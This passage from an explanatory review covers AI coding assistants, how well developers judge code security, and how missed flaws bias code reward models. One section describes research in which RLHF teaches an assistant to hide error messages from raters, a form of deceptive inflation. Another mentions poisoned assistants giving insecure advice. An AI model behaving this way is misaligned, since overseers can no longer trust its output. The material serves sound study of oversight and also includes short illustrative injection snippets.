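| Solutions open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The groups' security scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.077), though the difference favoured Gemini. The comparison covers only the 138 working solutions, which excluded 12 people from the free-Gemini group, 6 from the group without AI and 3 from the paid-Gemini group. Those excluded may have differed from the rest, so the remaining groups are no longer strictly random.

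Confidence hardly differed between the three groups, and the paper gives no significance test for it. Each group's average was well above the middle of the scale, while the average solution avoided about two of the five flaws. Nearly all solutions were open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command the user never intended. Only four participants reported doing anything about it, and none mentioned it as a difficulty. Far more participants said they had guarded against SQL injection, which was present in far fewer solutions.

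People with more programming experience wrote more secure code, but people who reported security experience did no better than the others. One participant said they trusted Gemini's code because they lacked the security knowledge to tell whether it was insecure. Another thought Gemini's notation for the values in an SQL query was wrong, changed it, and then found that the original had been correct.

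### Why the results differ

The table sets these studies beside the Stanford experiment.

| Study | Participants | Assistant | Task | Effect on security | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex | Five tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Less secure, borderline (p = 0.056 over all tasks) | Higher on all five tasks, no test |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | Linked list in C | Little or none | Not measured |
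| Asare, Nagappan and Asokan | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | Sign-in and transaction in C | Better on the harder task only | None cited in later papers |
| Yardim and colleagues | 21 students, 80 freelancers | Participants' choice, mostly ChatGPT | Password storage in Java | None from being told to use AI | Overconfidence with and without AI, no direct comparison |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 freelancers | Gemini | Web application in Python | Slightly better, not significant | Slightly higher, no test |
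| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot (GPT-4o) | TLS and OAuth in Java | None significant | None significant |

An assistant's effect on security depends heavily on how well people do without it. It can lower the share of secure answers only if some people would otherwise have written secure ones. Some unassisted participants wrote secure answers in the Stanford encryption task, but none did in the OAuth and TLS tasks. In *Lost at C*, the unassisted students already averaged about two severe flaws per function, and the model's suggestions were about as bad.

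The tasks also required different security measures. Encryption and password storage have well-known safe methods, so the outcome depends on whether the assistant suggests one and the programmer keeps it. Many of the flaws in the C study were missing checks on pointers, the memory addresses that a function receives, and both the students and the model often omitted these checks. The OAuth task needed protections that Copilot did not supply even when asked directly for better security.

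The assistants changed as well. In the Gemini study, people with the assistant wrote code with fewer SQL injection flaws than people without it, the reverse of the Stanford result. This may be because newer models more often suggest prepared statements like the one in function B, but the two studies also used different tasks, languages and participants. None of the studies gave the same task to people with an old model and people with a new one. The closest comparison was between free and paid Gemini, and it found no significant difference.

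In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelancers insecure advice on password storage from a manipulated ChatGPT. Yardim and colleagues cite that work as evidence that misplaced trust in such advice can harm security. Jost and colleagues describe another experiment, in which professional developers with a poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code. These results suggest that programmers do not reliably catch flawed suggestions. The security of assisted code therefore seems to depend fairly closely on the model's output, and figures from any one model soon become outdated.

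There is less evidence on confidence, because only the Stanford, Copilot and Gemini studies asked people both with and without AI to rate the security of the code they had just written. The average rating was higher with AI in the Stanford and Gemini studies, but the Copilot study found no reliable difference, so it remains unclear whether an assistant makes people more confident.

All these participants could program, but some people who now judge code cannot. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, note that nobody has directly measured how the gap between confidence and quality varies with experience in AI-assisted coding. They surveyed 162 people who build software mainly by prompting, a third of whom had no programming training. About 45 per cent of the professionals said they always check generated code before using it, and only people in the group without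 training said they never do.

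## What happens when developers are asked which of two programs is more secure

The experiments described so far tested people who were writing code, whereas a rater only chooses between two answers that somebody else has written. This could make a security flaw easier to see, because the rater sees the two programs side by side and has no work of their own to defend. But the flaw could also be harder to see, because a rater knows little about where the program will run and never has to get it working. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) warn in *Less is More*, an experiment on code review, that evidence about writing code may not carry over to reviewing it.

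Liu and colleagues built CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs of programs. In 207 of the pairs, one program has a known security flaw that the other lacks. When they built the benchmark, they asked developers which program in each of these 207 pairs was more secure.

### 207 pairs with a known answer

The flawed programs came from CyberSecEval, an earlier collection. Static analysers, which search source code for known patterns of flaw without running it, had detected 351 vulnerabilities in its Python code. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repair each one, then reran the analysers to confirm that the flaw was gone, which left 207 pairs of flawed and repaired programs. The other 144 flaws were presumably dropped because the repair failed. If so, the benchmark over-represents flaws that are simple to repair.

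GPT-4o also rewrote the request that went with each pair so that it fits both programs equally well. The original requests described the flawed program. One asked for a "SHA1 hash", so a rater who followed it to the letter would pick the program that used SHA-1 over the one that used SHA-256, a newer and stronger hash function. Real users do sometimes ask for the weaker method by name, and the benchmark leaves out such requests.

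The team stripped the comments from the code and shuffled the order of the two programs. They also kept only pairs with a clear winner, so a developer who called a security pair a tie was always wrong by the benchmark's standard.

### Many ties and few wrong choices

Three of the 18 developers judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. Two thirds of the developers had a degree in computer science. Forty-three per cent rated their Python skills as advanced and the rest as intermediate.

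The developers' accuracy was 84.9 per cent on correctness, 74.9 per cent on efficiency and 59.7 per cent on security. The security score seems little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but it depends heavily on how ties are scored. The developers judged 73.9 per cent of the security pairs equally secure, and Liu and colleagues gave each tie half a point, the same as the expected score for a guess.

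The published percentages for the 207 pairs fit only one set of counts: 153 ties, 47 correct choices and 7 wrong ones. The first calculation below gives the published score, and the second gives the accuracy on the pairs where the developers made a choice.

$$\frac{47 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 153}{207} \approx 0.597 \qquad\qquad \frac{47}{47 + 7} \approx 0.87$$

The same arithmetic works for the other two questions, because the paper gives the share of undecided pairs for each.

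| Question | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Published score | Right among decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (660 pairs) | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 93% |
| Efficiency (352 pairs) | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 78% |
| Security (207 pairs) | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% | 87% |

The developers rarely chose the vulnerable program as the more secure one, but they failed to see a difference in security in about three quarters of the pairs. When they did choose, they were right more often than on efficiency, where they nearly always made a choice and were wrong on about one pair in five.

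The 87 per cent figure comes from only 54 pairs, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 76 to 94 per cent. Those were probably also the easier pairs, so the developers would probably have been less accurate on the other 153 if they had had to choose. The benchmark gives no way to tell how much less.

These results are majority verdicts, so they don't show every developer's answer. If two developers called a pair a tie and the third spotted the flaw, the pair counted as a tie. A company that labels its preference data by majority vote would lose the third developer's correct answer in the same way.

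### Confidence and cost

No developer reported low confidence when judging security, correctness or efficiency. On security, 80.8 per cent of the confidence ratings were high and 19.2 per cent were very high. Developers were more confident about correctness, where 31.8 per cent of ratings were very high, and less confident about efficiency, where 11.3 per cent were.

The confidence scale had no step between low and high, so developers with mild doubts had to choose one or the other. Even so, they judged most pairs equally secure, which was wrong by the benchmark's standard, and they reported high confidence in those verdicts. In the user studies, people were also confident in wrong judgements about the security of their own code. In both cases, filtering out low-confidence judgements would not have caught the missed flaws.

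At about nine minutes a label, labelling each of the 207 security pairs three times would take roughly 93 hours. The labels produced 47 correct verdicts, or about one for every two hours of work. Liu and colleagues used California's minimum wage to estimate the cost of labelling at $6.10 per pair across all three questions, so a company that hires experienced programmers would pay considerably more.

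### The flaw that three developers preferred

In one published pair, all three developers chose the vulnerable program. Both programs run `ps`, a command that lists the processes running on a computer, for a process number that the caller supplies. They differ in how they start the command, along these lines:

```python
os.popen("ps -p " + pid)            # hands one line of text to the shell
subprocess.run(["ps", "-p", pid])   # starts ps and passes pid separately
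```

The shell is the program that interprets typed commands. If someone supplies `$(rm -rf *)` in place of a number, the shell in the first version runs the command inside the brackets and deletes files. The second version bypasses the shell and passes the same characters to `ps` as plain text, and `ps` finds no process of that name. The first version makes the same mistake as function A, but with the shell instead of the database.

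In another published pair, one program uses SHA-1 and the other uses SHA-256. A developer who can follow every step of both programs may still see no reason to prefer one without knowing about the published attacks on SHA-1. This kind of knowledge helps a rater far more than careful reading does. Most of the language models that Liu and colleagues tested as judges had this knowledge, and several chose the secure program in more than 95 per cent of the pairs.

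### How far the result carries

The developers were generalists, and Liu and colleagues suggest that judging security may require specialists. This is plausible, since two security engineers who tried out the code for *Less is More* before the experiment both found its two flaws. But generalists are more relevant to most preference data, because companies that collect labels in large numbers will find few security engineers to hire, and arena visitors need no qualifications.

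The labels came from tools, which also make mistakes. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared human checks of 1,080 programs written by language models with reports from two widely used analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL. Human reviewers judged 61 per cent of the programs secure and Semgrep classed 60 per cent as secure, but only 65 per cent of Semgrep's reports matched the human verdict on the same program. For CodeQL, 61 per cent of reports matched.

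These error rates do not apply directly to CodePrefBench, where an analyser had to flag one program and clear a repaired version of it. But some of the 153 ties may have been reasonable answers. An analyser flags SHA-1 wherever it appears, even though SHA-1 is safe in a program that uses it only to detect accidental damage to a file. A developer could reasonably call that program and its SHA-256 version equally secure. The benchmark's programs are also short and stand alone, so developers often could not tell what the code was for.

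Removing the comments could have affected the result in either direction. With a comment such as "use a list here to avoid the shell", the developers would have known where to look. But language models also write reassuring comments on faulty code, and Liu and colleagues removed comments from some of their training data because comments can make such code "sound right". Real answers usually come with comments and a paragraph of explanation, and the experiment does not show how people judge security when they can see both.

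All 207 pairs are in Python. Some of the flaws that Liu and colleagues print come from a single risky function, such as `exec`, which runs any text it receives as code. The flaws in the C studies were often missing memory checks, with no suspicious function name to notice. Raters may find those flaws harder to spot, but CodePrefBench did not test this.

Liu and colleagues asked developers specifically about security, which is the biggest difference from ordinary labelling. They did not also show developers the same pairs and simply ask which program they would use. When they left out the security criterion for two of the models they had trained as judges, accuracy on the security pairs fell by 13 and 18 percentage points. The best evidence on how the question affects people's judgements comes from experiments on code review.

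### Code review with and without a warning

In code review, a programmer reads a change a colleague has proposed and comments on it before it goes into the product. This is closer to a rater's work than writing code is, because the reviewer judges someone else's finished code. However, a reviewer sees only one version and has to find the flaw without a safe alternative to compare it with.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues describe an online experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers told them only that the study was about code review. For 80 participants, the code inserted an employee's ID directly into the text of a database query, as function A does with a student's name. For the other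 66, it accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could enter a negative number and gain from it.

Of the 80 participants who reviewed code with an SQL injection vulnerability, 52 found it. Only 14 of the 66 who reviewed code with an unchecked number found that flaw, although both are fixed by checking the user's input. People who spotted the injection often said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. The unchecked number has no textbook attack, so reviewers have to think of one themselves.

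The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the injection and 7 found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 never found the flaw in their code.

This design leaves some doubt about the cause, because people may find more on a second reading anyway. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which 76 people found on the first reading. Nobody newly reported it on the second, so rereading alone did not reveal everything, but by then the participants were looking for something else.

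*Less is More* avoids the problem by giving different instructions to different people. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that register users of a web service. The code had two flaws. It hashed passwords with MD5, which attackers can break, and it wrote failed database queries to a log file in full, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. One group received no special instructions. A second was told that the researchers were interested in security and received a definition of a vulnerability.

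The table combines the two experiments. In the first two rows, the last column counts everyone who had found the flaw by the end of the second reading. In the last two rows, it covers a separate group.

| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| MD5 for passwords | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
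| Password written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

According to the abstract of *Less is More*, asking reviewers to focus on security makes detection eight times as probable. That figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the change. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled, which is still a large effect for one added instruction. This fits an earlier study cited in *Less is More*, where Naiakshina and colleagues found that freelance developers stored passwords more securely when asked to.

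The one person who found the logging flaw without being prompted worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Others in the unprompted group said they had concentrated on structure and readability, or had assumed that someone else would assess security. People who missed the MD5 flaw most often said they lacked the knowledge to spot it. A prompt can redirect reviewers' attention, but they still need to know that attackers have broken MD5, and 16 of the 41 people who were prompted missed the flaw.

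Two further groups had a security checklist as well as the instruction. One checklist had 22 questions and the other had seven, all relevant to this code. Both included questions that pointed to the two flaws, but neither made a significant difference. With the long checklist, 20 of 35 people found the MD5 flaw, and with the short one 28 of 41 did. A company that adds a page of security guidance to its labelling instructions may therefore gain little more than it would by just asking labellers about security.

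Every reviewer in both experiments was given code with a real vulnerability, so the results do not show how often a prompt leads people to report flaws in safe code. In eight comments, reviewers who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. A rater who has to choose the more secure of two programs could make the same mistake and mark down a safe program for a bug unrelated to security.

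Both groups of reviewers were also volunteers who had finished a fairly long task. In the 2021 experiment, 146 of the 472 people who opened it supplied usable reviews, and in *Less is More*, 150 of 522 did. Most of these reviewers reviewed code every day. Casual raters would probably find fewer flaws than they did.

### What experience adds

Years of experience made little difference in either experiment. In 2021, Braz and colleagues found that years in professional development and years of using Java had no significant effect on the first review. How often participants had reviewed code in the past year mattered, as did whether they said they thought about vulnerabilities while programming. In *Less is More*, finding the logging flaw was linked to the habit of thinking about vulnerabilities but not to years of experience.

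The 2021 paper also cites an earlier experiment in which 30 hired developers searched a small web application for security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, and none of the developers found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some people report flaws more readily than others.

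Participants in the Stanford experiment with 44 and 48 years of programming experience also missed serious flaws, so a company that picks raters by seniority is unlikely to get much better security labels. Recent code review experience seems to be a better predictor of who will spot flaws, though these are correlations, and people who enjoy looking for flaws may also choose to review more code.

### Labelling without a security question

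Developers rarely raise security on their own. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed roughly 180 developers, most of whom reviewed code at least several times a week, and asked what they focus on in a review. Nine mentioned security, though more than half of the developers worked on software where it matters. When then asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. That answer may partly reflect what they thought they ought to say, and the same may be true when a company asks its raters whether they considered security.

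People who work with an AI assistant behave similarly. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 coding sessions, in which only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One read the assistant's code for updating a user's profile and saw at once that it took the user's identity from the request, so anybody could change another person's profile. The other asked the assistant about further security concerns and learned of a kind of attack they had not considered. The remaining twelve either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with flawed output. Fourteen sessions are too few for a reliable rate, but the conditions are close to those in which people normally use generated code, where nobody prompts them to check its security.

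Some current preference datasets also leave out security. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs, which were rated by 73 people with software engineering experience and a computer science degree. Each pair differed in one of four ways: the amount of commenting, the division into modules, readability, or complexity. The researchers wanted to study matters of taste, where both programs work, so leaving out security was reasonable for their purpose. But this means the labels record what experts like in code without any judgement of its security.

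The rating scale in that dataset had six steps, from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other, with no neutral point. Mokhova and colleagues left out the neutral point because people tend to choose the middle option when there is one. The developers in CodePrefBench could call two programs equally secure, and did so for 153 of 207 pairs. Without that option, they would have had to favour one program in each of those 153 pairs, and would probably have based their choice on something visible, such as length, layout or a familiar function.

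## How missing security judgements change a reward model trained on pairs

Raters who overlook security flaws choose between code samples by other qualities. Over thousands of pairs, their labels can give a reward model a weak preference for secure code, a stronger but accidental one, or a preference for vulnerable code. The outcome depends on how often raters notice flaws and on how much secure code appeals to those who don't. There are no good measurements of either for ordinary labelling, so the numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

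### From noticed flaws to scores

Take many pairs in which both programs do what the user asked but only one is secure. Suppose that a rater notices the flaw with probability *q* and then always picks the secure program. A rater who misses the flaw goes by visible qualities such as length, layout and familiarity, and picks the secure program with probability *v*. The secure program then wins with probability

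$$p = q + (1-q)\,v$$

Let *d* be the secure program's score minus the vulnerable program's score. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible, and under the Bradley–Terry formula this happens when the predicted probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>), equals *p*. Solving for *d* gives

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If raters noticed nine flaws in ten and split evenly on the rest, the secure program would win 95 per cent of the time and *d* would be 2.94. The table shows what happens if they notice only one flaw in five.

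| How the secure program looks to a rater who misses the flaw | *v* | Secure program wins | Score difference *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much like the vulnerable one | 0.5 | 60% | +0.41 |
| Better | 0.7 | 76% | +1.15 |
| Longer or fussier | 0.3 | 44% | −0.24 |

Two programs that differ only in using SHA-1 or SHA-256 belong in the top row. They look nearly the same, so the labels favour the more secure one only slightly. Small differences in style can outweigh that preference. If raters pick the shorter of two equally secure programs 70 per cent of the time, brevity adds 0.85 to the reward, about twice as much as security adds in that row.

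The student-table functions may belong in the middle row. Function B, with the prepared statement, is slightly shorter than function A and has fewer quotation marks to untangle. A rater who has never heard of SQL injection could prefer it for that reason alone, and the reward model would learn to score the secure version higher. This lasts only as long as secure code is also the tidier code. JavaScript has another way to put values into text, which gives a third version of the function's main line:

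```javascript
db.exec(`INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('${name}', ${age})`);
```

This line is as vulnerable as function A, but it is shorter than the line in function B and arguably easier to read. A reward model that had learned only to favour tidy code would score it highly.

The bottom row applies to the two ways of running `ps`, where the safe version takes more typing. It also applies to the directory task, because working out where a path really leads takes more code than checking its first few characters. The score difference turns negative when raters who miss the flaw pick the vulnerable program more than 1/(2(1 − *q*)) of the time. This threshold is 62.5 per cent if raters notice one flaw in five, and 52.6 per cent if they notice one in twenty. If raters notice at least half the flaws, the difference cannot turn negative, even if everyone who misses the flaw picks the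 vulnerable program.

The reward model may score security positively even when the difference in these pairs is negative. If brevity alone adds 0.85 to the score, the −0.24 in the bottom row is the sum of −0.85 for length and +0.61 for security. A reward model that had learned both effects would give its highest score to a program that was short and secure. To learn them separately, it needs enough pairs in which length and security vary independently. Some protections require extra code, however, and in those cases the answer that omits them still gets the higher score.

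### One hundred pairs and four ways to treat a tie

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs, each with one secure and one vulnerable program. They favour the secure program in 23 pairs and the vulnerable one in 3, and see no difference in the other 74. This split is hypothetical but close to the developers' verdicts on security in CodePrefBench. The reward model's preference depends on what its builders do with the 74 undecided pairs.

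| Treatment of the 74 undecided pairs | Wins for secure | Wins for vulnerable | Score difference *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 23 | 3 | +2.04 |
| Count each as half a win for both programs | 60 | 40 | +0.41 |
| Force a choice; 70% go to the shorter, vulnerable program | 45.2 | 54.8 | −0.19 |
| Force a choice; all go to the shorter, vulnerable program | 23 | 77 | −1.21 |

Dropping the ties leaves only 26 pairs, which show a strong preference for the secure program. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its share of wins runs from about 70 to 96 per cent. Those pairs also contain the flaws that raters can recognise. In the code review experiments, reviewers found SQL injection far more often than an unchecked number, so the decided pairs would probably give a reward model many examples of textbook flaws and few of other kinds.

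When raters have to choose, the secure program needs 27 of the 74 undecided pairs to reach 50 wins. The vulnerable program can therefore win up to 47 of them, or 63.5 per cent, before the sign changes. At 70 per cent the sign does change, even though the raters who saw a difference in security were right 23 times out of 26.

Letting raters mark ties would not necessarily prevent this. The developers in CodePrefBench marked ties when asked about security. A rater asked only to pick the better program will usually find some visible difference and have no reason to mark a tie. In ordinary labelling, raters would therefore probably choose by appearance in most of the 74 pairs, as in the last two rows of the table.

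Where raters do report ties, builders can use a formula that allows for them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two such extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. One, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, adds a number *ν* that sets how common ties are:

$$P(\text{secure wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-d}} \qquad P(\text{vulnerable wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{d}}$$

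The remaining probability is that of a tie, which is zero when *ν* = 1. Fitting the formula to the 23, 3 and 74 pairs gives *d* = 1.13 and *ν* = 10.4. In a real dataset, all the pairs would have to share one value of *ν*. If ties were rarer in the other pairs, *ν* would be smaller and the 74 ties would lower *d* further.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that the plain formula gives a biased measure of preference strength when there are ties, and proposes a correction. It leaves testing on human-labelled ties to future work. These methods make better use of real ties, but they still treat every tie as a sign that the two programs are about equally good. In the example, this is false for all 74 pairs, and the labels don't distinguish a missed flaw from a real tie.

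### Why more raters and more labels do not help

Companies often give the same pair to several raters and keep the majority's choice. This works well when most raters are right and a few slip up, but with hard flaws most raters are wrong. If each of three raters independently notices a flaw with probability 0.2, the chance that at least two notice it is

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

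A majority of the three therefore notices 10.4 per cent of the flaws, about half as many as one rater alone. With five raters, the figure falls to 5.8 per cent. Real raters are not fully independent, since some flaws are easier for everybody to notice. If all three noticed exactly the same flaws, the majority would notice 20 per cent of them, the same as a single rater.

Raters who miss the flaw also vote, and a majority vote amplifies any preference they have for one program. If each rater has a 45.2 per cent chance of choosing the secure program, as in the forced-choice example, the majority of three chooses it 42.8 per cent of the time, and *d* falls from −0.19 to −0.29.

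At least one of the three raters notices the flaw in 48.8 per cent of pairs. A company could let one well-explained report of a flaw override the other two votes. It would have to collect reasons along with votes and have someone check the reports, because false alarms would also get through.

A larger dataset does not solve the problem either. If the secure program wins 45.2 per cent of 100 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* runs from −0.59 to +0.20, so *d* could be positive or negative. With 10,000 pairs and the same share of wins, the interval runs from −0.23 to −0.15. The extra labels reduce the chance error but not the error that the raters share, so the builders become nearly certain of a preference for the vulnerable program.

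Another idea is to give more weight to labels from confident raters. In the forced-choice example, the sign would turn positive if each label from a rater who saw a difference in security counted about 1.5 times as much as other labels. Stated confidence is unlikely to produce such weights, because raters who overlook a flaw don't know they have a reason to doubt their choice. In CodePrefBench and the Stanford experiment, people who missed flaws were often confident.

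How strongly a rater prefers one program may be a better guide to whether they noticed a security flaw. A rater who has spotted an injection flaw has reason to call the other program "much better", while one who just likes shorter code may call the shorter program "slightly better". This is a conjecture, and the strength of preference would help only if the builders kept strong dissenting votes.

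### A theory of raters who see only part of what matters

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which raters have incomplete information. The theory covers training through a reward model. A rater sees only an observation of what an AI system did, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and estimates how good the result is on average under that belief. These estimates replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, but the learning algorithm treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything.

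Their idea is easy to apply to the two functions that add a student. Let *u* be the value a rater sees in a program apart from its security, *b* the probability the rater gives to its being vulnerable, and *c* the harm the rater would attach to a vulnerability. The rater's choice between A and B then depends on

$$(u_A - u_B) - c\,(b_A - b_B)$$

If the rater thinks the two programs are equally likely to be vulnerable, the second part is zero, however large *c* is. A rater who cares a lot about security then gives the same labels as one who doesn't care. Hiring people who value security therefore does little to improve the labels unless they can also tell which program has the flaw.

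Lang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons and observations fully determined by events, RLHF favours whatever behaviour looks best to the rater. If that behaviour is not actually the best, the trained system must show at least one of two faults relative to an ideal system. In "deceptive inflation", raters overestimate the trained system's results more than the ideal system's, and it looks better to them. In "overjustification", raters underestimate its results less, but it performs worse. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

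The paper's main example is an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a short instruction that hides error messages. If the rater is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, the assistant learns to hide failures instead of avoiding them. In a second example, the rater is too suspicious of a silent log, and the assistant learns to print long reports that the rater would rather not read.

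For a code model, inflation might mean labelling all inputs as safe in a comment above a query built by joining strings. Overjustification might mean adding a page of security explanation that reassures the rater but gets in the user's way. These examples are analogies, since Lang and colleagues did not study vulnerable code.

The theory still fits when a rater comparing function A with function B can read every character, provided we treat the program's text as the observation and include what an attacker later does with it in the full course of events. The theory allows the rater's belief to be any probability distribution, including a badly mistaken one. Lang and colleagues hope their work will encourage researchers to let raters observe everything, but seeing more of the code does not help a rater who does not know what an apostrophe does in SQL.

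*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes what an AI system did as a list of features, each present to some degree, and distinguishes the true degree from the degree the rater believes. The two can differ even when the rater sees everything. The paper's example is an attempted mathematical proof that the rater can read but is not competent to check. Function A can be described in the same way, since the feature "open to injection" is present in fact but absent from the rater's belief.

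If builders knew what a rater believed about each program, they could interpret the labels better. If a rater thought both functions were safe and voted for function A, builders would treat the vote as a preference for its style and wouldn't infer from it how much the rater values security. Lang and colleagues tested this approach with simulated raters in small versions of the software-installation examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four settings. Training that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

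Lang and Forré also prove that some uncertainty can remain even with unlimited labels and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. For instance, if a rater never believes that two programs differ in security, no number of labels can reveal how much the rater values security. They propose using large AI models to represent what raters believe, but have not tested this.

The results describe what training would eventually produce. Real training has limited data, and a penalty usually keeps the code model close to its starting point, so the theory indicates which way training pushes a model, but not how far the model will move. The theory also assumes that raters weigh probabilities consistently. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. They extend the argument to direct preference optimisation, so training without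 a reward model does not avoid the problem.

### What open datasets ask of their raters

NVIDIA has published an unusually full set of instructions for raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,857 involve code. The code raters had worked in software engineering. They were allowed to search the web but not to use language models.

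The raters had to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. For code, Wang and colleagues also asked them to check that there were enough comments and that the code followed established style. Nobody asked them to look for vulnerabilities, though they could still have counted any they spotted as mistakes under correctness. The flag for "unsafe content" covers requests for things such as illegal activity or hate speech, not flaws in programs.

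The omission arose because Wang and colleagues adapted their guidelines from an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which left out code. They added the points about comments and style when they extended the work to programs.

Raters scored each pair from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 (the same for Response 2), with no zero. If they thought the two responses were tied, they were to "slightly prefer the shorter one". A rater who missed a flaw in one of two otherwise equal answers would therefore choose the shorter one under this rule. If the rest of the two answers is the same, the rule favors function B over function A, but it favors the unsafe way of running `ps` over the safe one. Its overall effect on security depends on whether secure answers in the dataset are usually longer or shorter than vulnerable ones, which is an open question.

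Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to each other, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2, and rounded their average to a whole number. Because the scale has no zero, a pair with kept scores on both sides of the middle passes this filter only if all three are −1 or +1. Their average then rounds to zero, and the team did not train its reward models on such pairs. In every pair it did use, the three kept scores were therefore on the same side.

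Suppose four of five raters slightly prefer a vulnerable program because it is shorter, while the fifth sees an injection flaw and scores the other program as much better. The filter removes the fifth score as an outlier, and the pair enters training with the vulnerable program labelled as better. With three raters, a single dissenting score removes the pair from training, which avoids a wrong label but also discards the one correct judgement.

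Keeping only unanimous pairs strengthens a preference that raters share more than a majority vote does. If each of three raters has a 45.2 per cent chance of choosing the secure program, they choose it in only 36 per cent of the pairs on which they all agree, and *d* is three times as large, at −0.58.

After filtering, raters agreed very closely on the code pairs (weighted kappa 0.897). This shows that they applied the instructions consistently, but they would also agree if they all overlooked the same flaw.

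The raters also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for keywords linked to five qualities. For the code pairs, keywords for correctness appeared in 55.1 per cent of the justifications, for coherence in 54.0 per cent and for length in 38.0 per cent. Security was not one of the five qualities, so the analysis does not show how often raters mentioned it.

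Other open collections of human judgements about code differ in how they handle ties, but their general comparisons do not include a question about security either.

| Source of judgements | What people judge | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Helpfulness, correctness and clarity; for code, also comments and style | No tie option; prefer the shorter answer |
| Dataset by Mokhova and colleagues | Preference between programs that differ in comments, modularity, readability or complexity | No neutral option |
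| General-preference part of CodePrefBench, by Liu and colleagues | Which program the developer would use | Raters skip tied pairs |

Arena votes also record which answer a visitor would use. Anyone who trains on released arena data has to decide what to do with ties. Dropping the ties still leaves votes from people who overlooked a flaw and chose by appearance.

Most datasets that do treat security as a separate quality get their security labels from sources other than raters' opinions. CodePrefBench uses static analysers. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled more than 350,000 code preference pairs covering security, correctness, speed, memory use and readability. Many of the pairs come from changes programmers made to real projects on GitHub.

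Paul and colleagues also tested more than 50 existing reward models and found that they had limited ability to judge anything about code beyond functional correctness. One would expect this if their training data held little information about security. But the result does not show that inattentive raters are the cause, because developers train reward models on several kinds of data, many of which contain no human judgements of code.

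## What accepting a code suggestion says about its security

A model can learn about security from accepted suggestions only if developers accept secure suggestions more often than vulnerable ones. They probably do for some well-known flaws, but many other things affect acceptance, and some of them make developers less likely to accept secure code.

### How Cursor rewards its Tab model

The best-documented case is Cursor's Tab model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company wanted users to accept a larger share of its suggestions, because wrong ones distract people. One way to do this is to train a second model to predict whether a user will accept a suggestion, and to hide suggestions that score low. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found such a filter in GitHub Copilot, which skipped suggestions scoring below 15 per cent.

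Cursor chose to change the Tab model itself, using a policy gradient method. The model makes its choices partly at random, each choice earns a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded choices more likely. In symbols, training changes the model's weights *θ* in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(c,s)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid c)\,\right]$$

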